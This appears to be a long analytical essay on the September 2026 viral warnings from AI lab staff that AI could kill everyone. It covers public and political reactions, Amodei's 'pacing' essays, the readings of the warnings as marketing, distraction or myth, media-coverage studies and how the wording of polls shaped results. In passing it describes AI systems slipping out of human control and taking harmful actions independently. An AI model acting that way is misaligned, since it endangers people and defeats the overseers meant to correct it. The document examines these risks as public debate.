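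The literal claim that AI could kill everyone was also widely seen, but much less widely than the first post's famous view count suggests. That post doesn't mention extinction and has only the phrase about gambling with our lives. The third post, which contains the literal claim and a denial that it was marketing, had 24.1 million views when Zeteo collected it on September 10, roughly a sixth as many as the first. Hubinger's reply, which displays part of the third post beneath it, had 40.2 million.

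The people who replied were an even smaller and less typical group. Hubinger's post drew about one reply for every 8,600 views and one for every 12 likes, compared with one for every 90 likes on Coxon's third post. A high ratio of replies to likes often means that people are arguing with a post. People may have been angrier with Hubinger, who agreed that his industry might kill everyone but was staying in it, than with Coxon, who had left. Those who replied were all users of one social network who felt strongly enough to respond, so we can learn little from them about the wider public.

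News coverage took the claim to people who don't use X, and changed it slightly. On September 9, a news program carried by the public television station TPT read the third post aloud, including the sentence about marketing, so its viewers heard the claim as Coxon had made it. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, told readers of a San Diego television station's website that AI could kill "the entire human species". But Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026) describes worries that AI could "wipe out civilization and launch cyberattacks". That is closer to collapse than to extinction, and it groups the end of civilization with cyberattacks, which already happen every day.

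### Why an old debate came as news

Axios reported that the panic began after millions of people "discovered" that leading AI researchers routinely debate and calculate the risk of human extinction. Hundreds of researchers and executives had already publicly signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Hinton had been giving his 10–20% estimate in interviews for years. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman wrote in CNN's *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon's revelations were "also not new", and that Anthropic began when OpenAI employees left over safety concerns. Lichtenberg counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement of this kind since 2023.

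Perhaps most people had never come across the earlier warnings. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million, both far below Coxon's figure.

The earlier posts were also vaguer. Lichtenberg calls Leike's message "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but in the line he quotes, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which a reader could take as a complaint about management. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril", which people say about many things. Neither wrote in these lines that AI might kill everyone, so someone who had read and understood both could still have been shocked by Coxon's third post.

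That explanation doesn't work for the 2023 statement, which used the word "extinction" and made headlines around the world. Many people likely heard the warning but took it for exaggeration or public relations. The best evidence is how the insiders wrote in September. Hubinger said that they "really do" believe it, Turner used the word "literally", and Thomas swore that they were "actually" scared. People add such words when they expect disbelief. These researchers evidently thought the public had doubted that their warnings were sincere, though they may have judged the public by the people who argue with them online.

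Axios found that people widely took Hubinger's post as either a terrible communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing just before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The marketing reading implies that he was insincere, but anyone who called the post a blunder had accepted that he meant it, because the blunder was to say publicly what the company believes and would rather not say. Those people were also surprised that he meant it, or at least that he said so, even though his chief executive had signed the extinction statement three years earlier.

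Hubinger's position in the company probably mattered as well. Most people see Hinton as a retired academic and Yudkowsky as a critic, but here the person responsible for making a product safe was saying that it might kill everyone and that there was no plan to prevent it. According to paddo, the thread spread because people still working at the companies confirmed it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people who have kept a belief to themselves see others express it and feel free to do the same.

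Lichtenberg suggests a less flattering mechanism, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. A claim starts to seem plausible because people keep hearing it, and they keep hearing it because it seems plausible. This works equally well for true and false claims, so Coxon's huge audience is no evidence that he was right. Each mechanism could have influenced different people. Some of the researchers' readers may have acquired the belief from a viral post, but the researchers themselves did not. They had already expressed their fears in July, when more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development.

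Lichtenberg also argues that the public was ready to hear bad news about AI. A majority had come to oppose data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems, that spring, and people were worried about their electricity bills. This is a reason to doubt that millions had come to understand the warning. Someone angry about a nearby data center might share Coxon's post because it makes AI companies look reckless, without believing that humanity could go extinct.

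Some people took the claim literally and were appalled by the speakers. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport treats Hubinger's sentence as a threat. This is a fair response to a literal reading, though the researchers may not have expected it. They were trying to warn people about a danger, but they also work for a company that is helping to create it.

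### How the companies answered

Anthropic first gave CBS a standard line that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", while OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had spoken up two days before Coxon. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands how serious the stakes are.

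Dario Amodei replied at length on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they make AI models more capable, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He had become convinced of this over the previous few months, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He also noted that Anthropic's warnings had brought accusations of hype and "doomerism". The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

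The essay's tone is very different from that of Hubinger's post. Amodei lists the serious risks of AI as losing control of AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and severe economic disruption. The first two could kill everyone, but he leaves readers to infer that. Coxon had said executives do exactly this. Someone who honestly thinks extinction is only one of several things to worry about would also be expected to write this way, so it's impossible to tell from the essay whether Amodei was softening his words.

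Coxon and Amodei agreed less about remedies. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving AI models, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". After comparing their texts, paddo concluded that they agreed about the danger but disagreed about who should be in control.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a similar objection. He reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had responded favorably to the proposal, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race. Karpf's argument would hold even if Amodei were sincere, because sincerity doesn't make someone the right person to put in charge.

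### How politicians answered

As Donald Trump was leaving Dallas on September 10, reporters asked him about concerns that AI could cause human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. He worried that the United States would be "put in a very bad position" if it didn't win the race, in which he thought it led China by about a year. Constantin (2026) reports the exchange in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*. Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026) also reports that staying ahead of China was his priority.

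Trump seems to have understood the warning, since he was asked about human extinction and answered that it didn't concern him. After Amodei's essay, he turned to a different target and attacked critics who wanted to slow AI down (The New Indian Express, *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as 'negative' forces*, 2026). *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* (Hagstrom, 2026) reports that he also insisted AI would be "more good than bad". Amodei could agree with that, since he puts the chance of a very good outcome at 75%.

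A senior Pentagon official also rejected the warning and called it a "doom loop", according to Constantin. The response in Congress was more favorable and came from both parties. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, proposed a ban on superintelligence and, Axios reported, invited senators to a briefing on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. The ban is aimed at the danger Coxon described, unlike rules on data centers or jobs. But Sanders had been working on legislation to pause AI before the thread appeared, so his proposal can't be credited to Coxon.

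Reactions abroad were similar. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of Parliament proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. The European Union called for global rules before Trump's planned meeting with China's leader, Xi Jinping.

In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, security experts told Hall that the AI incidents already on record justify tighter oversight but not panic. A government could act on that advice without deciding whether extinction is possible.

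### From extinction to pacing

On November 30, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through them one by one in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, which also has a section on OpenAI's wish to pace development. The principles include requirements to assess risks, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

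In the second essay, Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Whether people lose control of a model depends, for example, on how carefully its developers train it and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore thinks it is fundamentally wrong to imagine, as he says some people do, that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. Hubinger's post had probably encouraged that idea by giving the risk only as "more than 10%", though Hubinger need not disagree with Amodei.

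Mowshowitz was frustrated that Amodei again opened with AI's great potential. He also felt that Amodei asserted, without arguing for it, that things would turn out well if everyone did their jobs. Coxon had made a similar complaint in September, that executives choose their words to sound sensible.

The argument over extinction continued. On November 23, the psychologist Steven Pinker published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), a long essay on what he sees as the difference between AI safety and AI doom. The title echoes a comic song by Tom Lehrer about nuclear war.

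## The case for reading the warnings as marketing, distraction or myth

Many people who heard the September warnings took them as a sales pitch, a bid for favorable laws, a distraction from harms that AI already causes, or a retelling of an old story about the end of the world, rather than as a forecast. Others kept the word "existential" but gave it a milder meaning.

People who call the warnings marketing, distraction or myth could mean that the speaker doesn't believe the warning or that the warning is false, which are separate claims. A roofer who tells a homeowner that the roof is about to leak will earn money if the homeowner believes it, but the roofer may still be sincere and may also be right. The motive is a good reason to get a second opinion, but someone has to inspect the roof to know whether it is sound.

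### Fear as advertising

Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, gives a careful version of the marketing reading in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. Serazio argues that investors have put so much money into AI that only an extraordinarily powerful technology could repay them, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the human race. Customers who hear that AI might wipe out civilization will assume that it can also handle everyday tasks such as answering email.

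Coxon had written that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Serazio replies that even if the risks are real, the warnings can help sell shares, and he calls the public worrying of Coxon, Amodei and others part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". His claim is about how the warnings affect investors and customers and doesn't accuse anyone of lying, so proof that Coxon was sincere wouldn't refute it.

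Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, had made a related point in a 2021 essay on "criti-hype", criticism that accepts a company's boasts but calls the results terrible instead of wonderful. For instance, a critic who warns that an app controls people's minds has accepted the app maker's account of how well it works. Vice later applied the idea to AI in a podcast with Vinsel, describing talk of ruin as "what people tell you when they're selling something".

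Vinsel's objection works only if the boasts are false, because a critic who believes a maker's accurate claims about its product is well informed. This matters more now than it did in 2021, because *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes AI systems that solve problems beyond human capacity. Such abilities don't show that AI could kill everyone, but they make it harder to dismiss the warnings as repeated marketing claims.

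There is also little evidence that the warnings bring in money, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues found none in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, as the warnings grew louder, but the team thinks it more likely that ChatGPT caused both by exciting investors and alarming researchers. The team isn't entirely neutral, since one member works at the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development.

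Serazio's own research gives another reason for doubt. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and reports themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The commercials show AI organizing book clubs and helping children write fan letters. If fear of extinction sold AI to the public, one would expect at least some commercials to use it.

The people with the most AI to sell have mostly tried to reassure the public. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most AI chips, has dismissed the danger for years. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives also played down the risks of their products.

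Defenders of the marketing reading can answer that frightening talk benefits only some companies. Amazon and Meta had large businesses to protect, while a young laboratory had to convince investors and recruits that it was working on the most important technology in history. This is plausible, but much narrower than the claim that the AI industry invented the danger to advertise itself.

The fear is older than the companies. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could improve its own intelligence, and Bostrom was writing about human extinction by 2002. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Nobody made up the warning to sell chatbots, though somebody could have found it useful later. By November 2023, when OpenAI was famous,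 Altman was saying he didn't think we would all go extinct. A cynic would say he stopped giving the warning once he had investors. Or he may have changed his mind, or felt pressure from lawyers and investors to sound calmer.

Commercial motives explain even less of what people outside the companies say. Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticize it freely, and Bengio is a university professor. Academics have interests too, such as attention and research funding, but they don't get richer when Anthropic's shares rise. Thomas, who does, said he would trade his shares for a slightly better chance of survival. He only said this, but Coxon gave up shares that would have become his in two months.

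In the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026, before offering its shares to the public, Anthropic both promoted itself to investors and warned them about its technology. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Ortutay counts 93 pages of risks in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages. Anthropic also described the danger as a business risk, writing that if models develop too fast for its safety measures, this "could adversely affect our business".

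Companies have to disclose risks in these filings, and their lawyers tend to include anything that shareholders might later sue over. The warning is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic's executives believe, and the length of the risk section is even weaker evidence. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the section is 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, has the next longest in the comparison, at 50,400 words.

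The founders' letter to shareholders is more revealing. It describes Anthropic as a company founded largely to help the world "realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers", and Ortutay notes that Anthropic presents the share offering as a step toward reducing the risks. This makes the danger a reason to invest, as Serazio argued, though the founders may believe what they wrote. A company that sincerely thought AI was dangerous, and trusted itself to handle it better than its rivals would, could write the same letter as one that brought up the danger only to attract investors.

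### Rules that suit the leaders

A warning can also benefit a large AI company by leading to regulation that smaller competitors can't easily afford. Suppose a government fears extinction and requires every developer of advanced AI to pass safety audits that cost $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it on audits, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half. The large company might welcome the rule and offer to help write it.

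Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has been one of the loudest proponents of this reading. The Republican politicians JD Vance and Ted Cruz have also argued versions of it, although Cruz was taking the risk seriously by September 2026. Leading companies have asked for rules. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* notes that OpenAI cited "existential risks" when it called for an international agency to regulate research on artificial general intelligence.

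Critics disagree about what kind of law the companies are supposed to want. In the audit example, fear leads to strict rules that only rich companies can afford. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which Swoboda and colleagues summarize, argued nearly the opposite, that talk of doomsday feeds a race between nations, which weakens calls for regulation and lets a small group of executives dominate the discussion. Each account could be right about some companies at some times. But the theory doesn't predict much if strict rules and weak rules both count as evidence for it.

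In 2024, a California bill tested the idea that big AI companies spread fear of catastrophe to bring about regulation. The bill, which the legislature passed, addressed catastrophic risks from the largest AI models and would have applied mainly to big companies. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he feared it would hurt the state's AI companies and partly because it overlooked smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

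A company can oppose one law and still want another, especially one it would help draft. Amodei's proposal to pace development raises a suspicion of self-interest, because Anthropic was ahead when he made it. But that suspicion is no reason to think the danger is imaginary.

### Attention taken from present harms

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has described the claim that AI is an existential threat as a diversion, and has pointed out that some of the people making it invest heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch would rather focus on known problems, such as misinformation, biased training data and the erosion of privacy. Legislators have limited time and newspapers have limited space, so attention to extinction leaves less for people such as those whom a biased system has turned down for a loan.

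Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, updated this argument six days after Coxon's thread. Bode thinks the larger danger is that the regulators who should protect the American public no longer function. He expects companies to use AI to make health care harder to get and to undercut organized labor. He complains that words such as "fascism", "corruption" and "deregulation" were conspicuously absent from the coverage of Coxon's warning.

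Bode thinks the researchers are sincere but wrong. He says they "got spooked by their own card tricks", and he accuses Altman and Elon Musk of opportunism for exploiting the fear once it had spread. He describes the researchers as fearing that software will gain "full human-level awareness", but the claim that AI could kill everyone doesn't depend on awareness. A system would only have to pursue its goals very effectively. Bode also accepts that criminals might use AI to develop bioweapons or take down an energy grid, so he agrees with more of the warning than his title suggests.

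Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument in steps so that they can check each one.

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment; it lets executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation; it lets companies steer public debate toward future risks; and it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.
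3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

They find little support for the first step. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems in the same period that he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. The second step assumes that attention to one danger must take attention away from another, but they cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics grew or held steady while concern about extinction rose.

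That evidence doesn't quite refute the critics. Interest in present harms could have grown less than it would have without the talk of extinction, and Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some tradeoff. To find out, researchers have to show the warning to some people and not to others, and compare their other concerns. Several teams have done this.

If the warnings do distract people from present harms, whether that is bad depends on how likely extinction is. If AI has a 1% chance of killing eight billion people, the expected toll is 80 million deaths, and it would be odd to object to people discussing it. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, and present harms may well deserve more attention.

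This disagreement lies behind an exchange that sounded simply rude. According to *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Hinton told CNN in 2023 that Gebru's concerns were different from his and were not "existentially serious". That ranking depended on his belief that extinction was a real possibility. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, ranks the concerns the other way because she considers the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Critics who call the warnings a distraction without first arguing that the danger is small leave out the most important part of their argument.

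### End times and killer robots

People have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, and the AI version resembles earlier ones. In it, a being of godlike intelligence is coming, the date is near but uncertain, and the few who understand must persuade everyone else before it arrives. Science fiction has similar stories about robots. If people find the warning convincing because they already know the story, its popularity is weak evidence that it is true.

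Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, found several versions of this argument on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show about technology. One speaker compared talk of doom to a new religion, saying that its believers make up a mechanism when asked for one. Two blamed a century of stories about robot takeovers. Another suggested that prominent men in science are used to being the smartest people around and feel threatened by a smarter machine. Each of these explanations could hold even if the people giving the warnings sincerely believe them.

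The comparison to science fiction fits some of the people who issue warnings. Koçak and colleagues found four speakers who described machines that turn hostile and attack their makers, as in "Terminator" or "Frankenstein". But the comparison doesn't fit the argument that 12 speakers gave, in which a very capable system pursues goals that have no place for humans, without rebelling or being hostile to anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument.

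Even a close resemblance to an earlier story wouldn't show that the warning was false. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, three decades before anyone built one. Someone who dismissed the Manhattan Project because it resembled Wells's novel would have been wrong. The resemblance does justify some distrust of how gripping the warning feels, and a closer look at the steps in its argument.

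The comparison with religion is stronger where the warnings are vague. Believers in a coming apocalypse often keep their faith after the date passes, and a p(doom) with no date can't be proved wrong. Two of the podcast's speakers went further, arguing that nobody can validly give a probability for something that has never happened and has no known mechanism. That would rule out too much, because people had to judge the risk of nuclear war before one had happened. Coxon at least gave a date, the end of the decade, but he said only that AI "could" kill everyone by then, so survival wouldn't prove him wrong.

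### A milder sense of "existential"

Some writers use the same alarming word for a different danger. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits argued in a 2023 Scientific American essay that AI endangers human judgment rather than human survival. He also worried that recommendation systems replace the chance discoveries people value, and that students will lose a way of learning to think critically if chatbots put an end to writing assignments. He saw the warnings as a distraction as well, because he thought fantasies of cataclysm "obscure these more subtle costs".

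Eisikovits set extinction aside partly because he thought AI was nowhere near able to do as much damage as COVID-19, which had killed almost seven million people, or the atomic bombs of 1945, which had killed probably more than 200,000. His other reason was that the AI of the time carried out specific tasks and couldn't plan the chain of goals needed to, say, shut down a city's traffic to get someone a restaurant table. Those premises are out of date, because AI systems now plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, and Anthropic's filing warns that they could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". The signers of the 2023 statement were also worried about future systems, so the limits of existing ones didn't answer their concern.

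Eisikovits's worry about skills doesn't depend on any of that, since people could lose the habit of judging for themselves even if AI couldn't kill them. But his headline calls AI an existential threat, and the Truthdig article says most people probably take "existential risk" to mean extinction. Someone who saw only the headline could easily count him among the people he was arguing against.

Still, his concern can overlap with the literal warning when it extends to gradual disempowerment or even collapse. One speaker on the Fridman podcast argued that dependence on AI could make humanity forget how to maintain civilization. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* allows for such cases by distinguishing an accumulative catastrophe, in which social harms build up past a critical threshold, from a sudden and decisive one.

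### How many Americans think it is marketing

The public is less suspicious of the warnings than the commentary might suggest. The London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico on September 13–15, 2026, within a week of Coxon's thread. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make the leaders' products seem more powerful or important.

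Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes the 26% as people who saw a "marketing stunt" and calls them "a loud minority". The poll supports calling them a minority, but it did not measure how vocal they were. They were a large minority, equivalent to about 70 million adults. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points, far too small to account for the gap between the two answers.

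About a quarter of the respondents gave neither answer. Some of them may have agreed with Serazio that a warning can be both sincere and good for business, a view that is hard to express when choosing between belief and marketing. The item was about AI leaders, so it doesn't show what people thought of Coxon, who had just quit, or of Hinton, who has no company to promote.

The two figures also don't show how many people accept or reject the danger. A respondent could think that Amodei believes the warning but is mistaken, or that he is trying to attract business but AI is dangerous anyway.

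### How often the readings appear in the media

If talk of extinction were crowding out other problems, it should feature heavily in the news. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined how much coverage it gets. They collected English-language articles about AI that national news outlets published between January 2022 and October 2024, and could retrieve the text of 42,853. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, found 16,312 that reported harms and summarized each harm. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries by hand, with almost perfect agreement, and the model labeled the rest.

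| Kind of harm | Share of articles reporting harms |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as bias and loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as overreliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction or loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

An article could report several kinds of harm, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Existential risks appeared in about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of all the AI articles the team retrieved. Cognitive harms, including the kind that worries Eisikovits, appeared about twice as often. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks in 9.1% of articles, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets.

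These figures count against the distraction argument for that period, but they are rough. The model put about 15% of the hand-sorted summaries into a plainly wrong category, and the team couldn't retrieve most of the articles they identified, often because of paywalls. A front-page story about extinction counts the same as a passing mention. More importantly, the researchers recorded which harms an article mentioned but not what the writer thought of them, so an article that ridiculed the fear of extinction could count the same as one that shared it.

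*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) concluded that news about AI became more focused on risk, or more alarmist, after ChatGPT appeared. It based this on the use of danger-related "frames", the types of situation that particular words call to mind. Chance alone would produce such a change less than once in a thousand times. The measure is imprecise, because words such as "risk", "harm" and "safe" can all trigger a danger frame. Only about 48% of the instances of the frame for risky situations mentioned AI as part of the situation.

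Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, used a wider range of sources, with millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 and 57 interviews with AI professionals. They used a computer to group the texts by topic, then read the most typical ones and asked the professionals about them. One of the main disputes they found was whether to slow down or speed up AI. The method is good for learning how people frame AI, but the size of a topic doesn't show how many people accept the warning, because it can contain texts by people on both sides.

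Koçak and colleagues came closest to counting how often people read the warnings as rhetoric. They used several language models to extract arguments from podcast episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196. The speakers reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

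Most of the optimists took the warnings literally and argued that they were wrong. Few relied on reading them as marketing, distraction or myth. Four of their arguments were that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions and crowds out real concerns, and four more were about religion, fiction and status. Ten were that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, and eight were that the danger lies in human misuse. When the researchers compared optimists with pessimists, about two-thirds of the underlying disagreements were about forecasts or cause and effect.

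Guests who spend hours with a friendly host may be more polite about other people's motives than Bode is on his own website. They are also mostly experts or near-experts, and someone who thinks the subject is hype has little reason to discuss it at length. None of the four studies covers Reddit or extends to September 2026, so they can't show how many of the people who replied to Coxon and Hubinger saw the warnings as marketing.

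## What polls find when they ask whether AI could end humanity

Most people haven't chosen to talk about AI, unlike journalists, researchers and podcast guests, and pollsters usually ask them closed questions, which offer fixed answers to choose from. Since 2023, American pollsters have asked several such questions about AI and human survival, and the share of people who seem to accept the danger has ranged from about a quarter to about three quarters.

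The lowest figure comes from The Argument magazine's poll of registered voters, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The highest is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In between, 53% told Yahoo and YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity, according to Android Central, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk in the Politico poll that The Express Tribune covered.

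Most of the spread between these polls probably comes from differences in their questions. If they all measured the same opinion, belief in the danger would have halved between October 2025 and June 2026 and then more than doubled by mid-September. Coxon's warning came in the second period and may explain some of the increase, but it's hard to think of anything in the first that would have reassured a quarter of the country.

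Two other polls from 2026 are easy to mistake for evidence about extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but a model could do that without killing everyone. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two waves of interviews, neither of which included a question about human survival. The closest question was about AI's effect on the United States.

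| Poll | Who answered | Question | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 23–27, 2025 | 1,770 adults | Whether "AI will destroy humanity" | Likelihood | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| The Argument, May 29–June 3, 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity would go extinct because of AI | Likelihood | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First, September 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 adults | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Size of risk, from none to "almost certain" | 63% at least moderate |
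| CBS News, September 2026 | Adults | Whether AI models will act on their own "to harm people" | Worry | Most worry |
| Quinnipiac, published September 30, 2026 | Adults | Whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very, somewhat, not so or not at all concerned | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Annenberg, February 17–March 20, 2026 | 1,330 adults | AI's impact on the United States over ten years | Very positive to very negative | 42% negative |
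| Annenberg, June 16–July 19, 2026 | 1,320 adults, mostly the same people | The same | The same | 39% negative |

### One set of answers, four headlines

Even a single poll can produce most of that range. Public First asked people to choose among five levels of risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune reports that 17% called the risk "almost certain", 20% significant and 26% moderate. A Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik adds that 15% thought there was a risk but not a large one, and 7% denied that there was any. That leaves 15% who didn't answer.

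Whoever writes the headline has to decide which answers count as a yes.

| Answers counted | Sum | A headline they would support |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | One in six Americans almost certain AI could destroy humanity |
| Almost certain or significant | 17 + 20 = 37% | More than a third see a significant risk |
| Moderate or higher | 37 + 26 = 63% | Most Americans see at least a moderate risk |
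| Any risk at all | 63 + 15 = 78% | Nearly eight in ten say AI could destroy humanity |

All four would be accurate. Someone who wanted to play down the fear could even use the 63% again, because 37% called the risk significant or almost certain, which leaves 63% who did not.

Sputnik led with the 78%. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) counted only people who saw at least a moderate risk, and described them as afraid. Landymore's headline called the majority "terrified". The question as reported measured only how large people thought the risk was, and a person can think a risk is moderate without fearing it, as most drivers do.

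Whether there is a majority depends on the people who chose "moderate," the most popular answer. It is a comfortable choice for somebody who has never thought about the matter and doesn't want to sound complacent or hysterical. The labels may also have pushed people toward it. Landymore describes the next answer down as a "very small" risk. If that was the wording, anyone who considered the risk small, but not very small, had to choose between "moderate" and "very small."

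The polls also differ in how many respondents took a side. Quinnipiac's four answers add up to 98%, while 15% of Public First's respondents were undecided. Leaving those people out raises Public First's figure from 63% to 74% (63 ÷ 85), almost the same as Quinnipiac's 73%. The questions were different, so this doesn't prove that the two polls found the same opinion, but how easily respondents could avoid answering could by itself explain a ten-point gap. Politico's margin of error is much smaller than that gap.

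### Likely, could, risk and concerned

Someone who thinks there is a 15% chance that AI will kill everyone, the middle of Hinton's range, would probably tell The Argument that extinction was not likely. The same person might well tell Public First that the risk was significant, and tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned. They would be counted in both the 63% and the 73% but not in the 27%, without having contradicted themselves.

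Counting only people who answer "likely" would class Hinton as a doubter, along with Amodei, who gives a 25% chance that things go very badly. The 27% figure therefore doesn't show how many Americans agree with the people issuing the warnings, most of whom say the risk of extinction is far too high without saying that extinction is likely. According to Jain's headline, a quarter of voters think AI "could" end humanity, but those voters had said "likely". The number who think it could happen must be larger.

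Respondents seem to use "likely" loosely, though it normally means more probable than not and so should be the strictest of the four words. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 44% considered AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. The figure was 70% for nuclear weapons, 62% for an act of God and 25% for an alien invasion. It's hard to believe that a quarter of American adults expect aliens to exterminate us, so some of them must have meant only that they wouldn't rule it out. Some of the people who say "somewhat likely" about AI presumably mean the same.

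In the Yahoo poll, 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 60% thought it likely that AI would help solve problems such as cancer and climate change, according to Android Central. These figures add up to 113%, so at least 13% of respondents thought both were likely. They may have expected the cures to come first, or they may have been agreeing that AI will be very powerful without having a settled view of where it will lead.

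Yahoo and The Argument both asked what was likely, yet their results were 26 points apart. One polled adults and the other registered voters, but those populations don't differ enough to explain the gap. The wording also differed. "Extinct" is more exact than "destroy humanity", which can also mean collapse, or the ruin of everything that makes life worthwhile, with plenty of survivors. Yahoo also asked about several other bold statements on AI's future, and agreeing with some of those may make it easier to agree with another. Because the polls differed in all these ways at once, nobody can tell from them how much each difference contributed.

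People can agree that something "could" happen, such as an asteroid killing everyone, while thinking it very unlikely. Quinnipiac's wording was especially easy to accept because it described future systems that "could potentially" threaten human survival rather than end it. Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could honestly say they were concerned. Three years earlier, YouGov had found large majorities for a similarly mild claim. According to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race. Quinnipiac's 73% is therefore no evidence that Americans have been persuaded since then.

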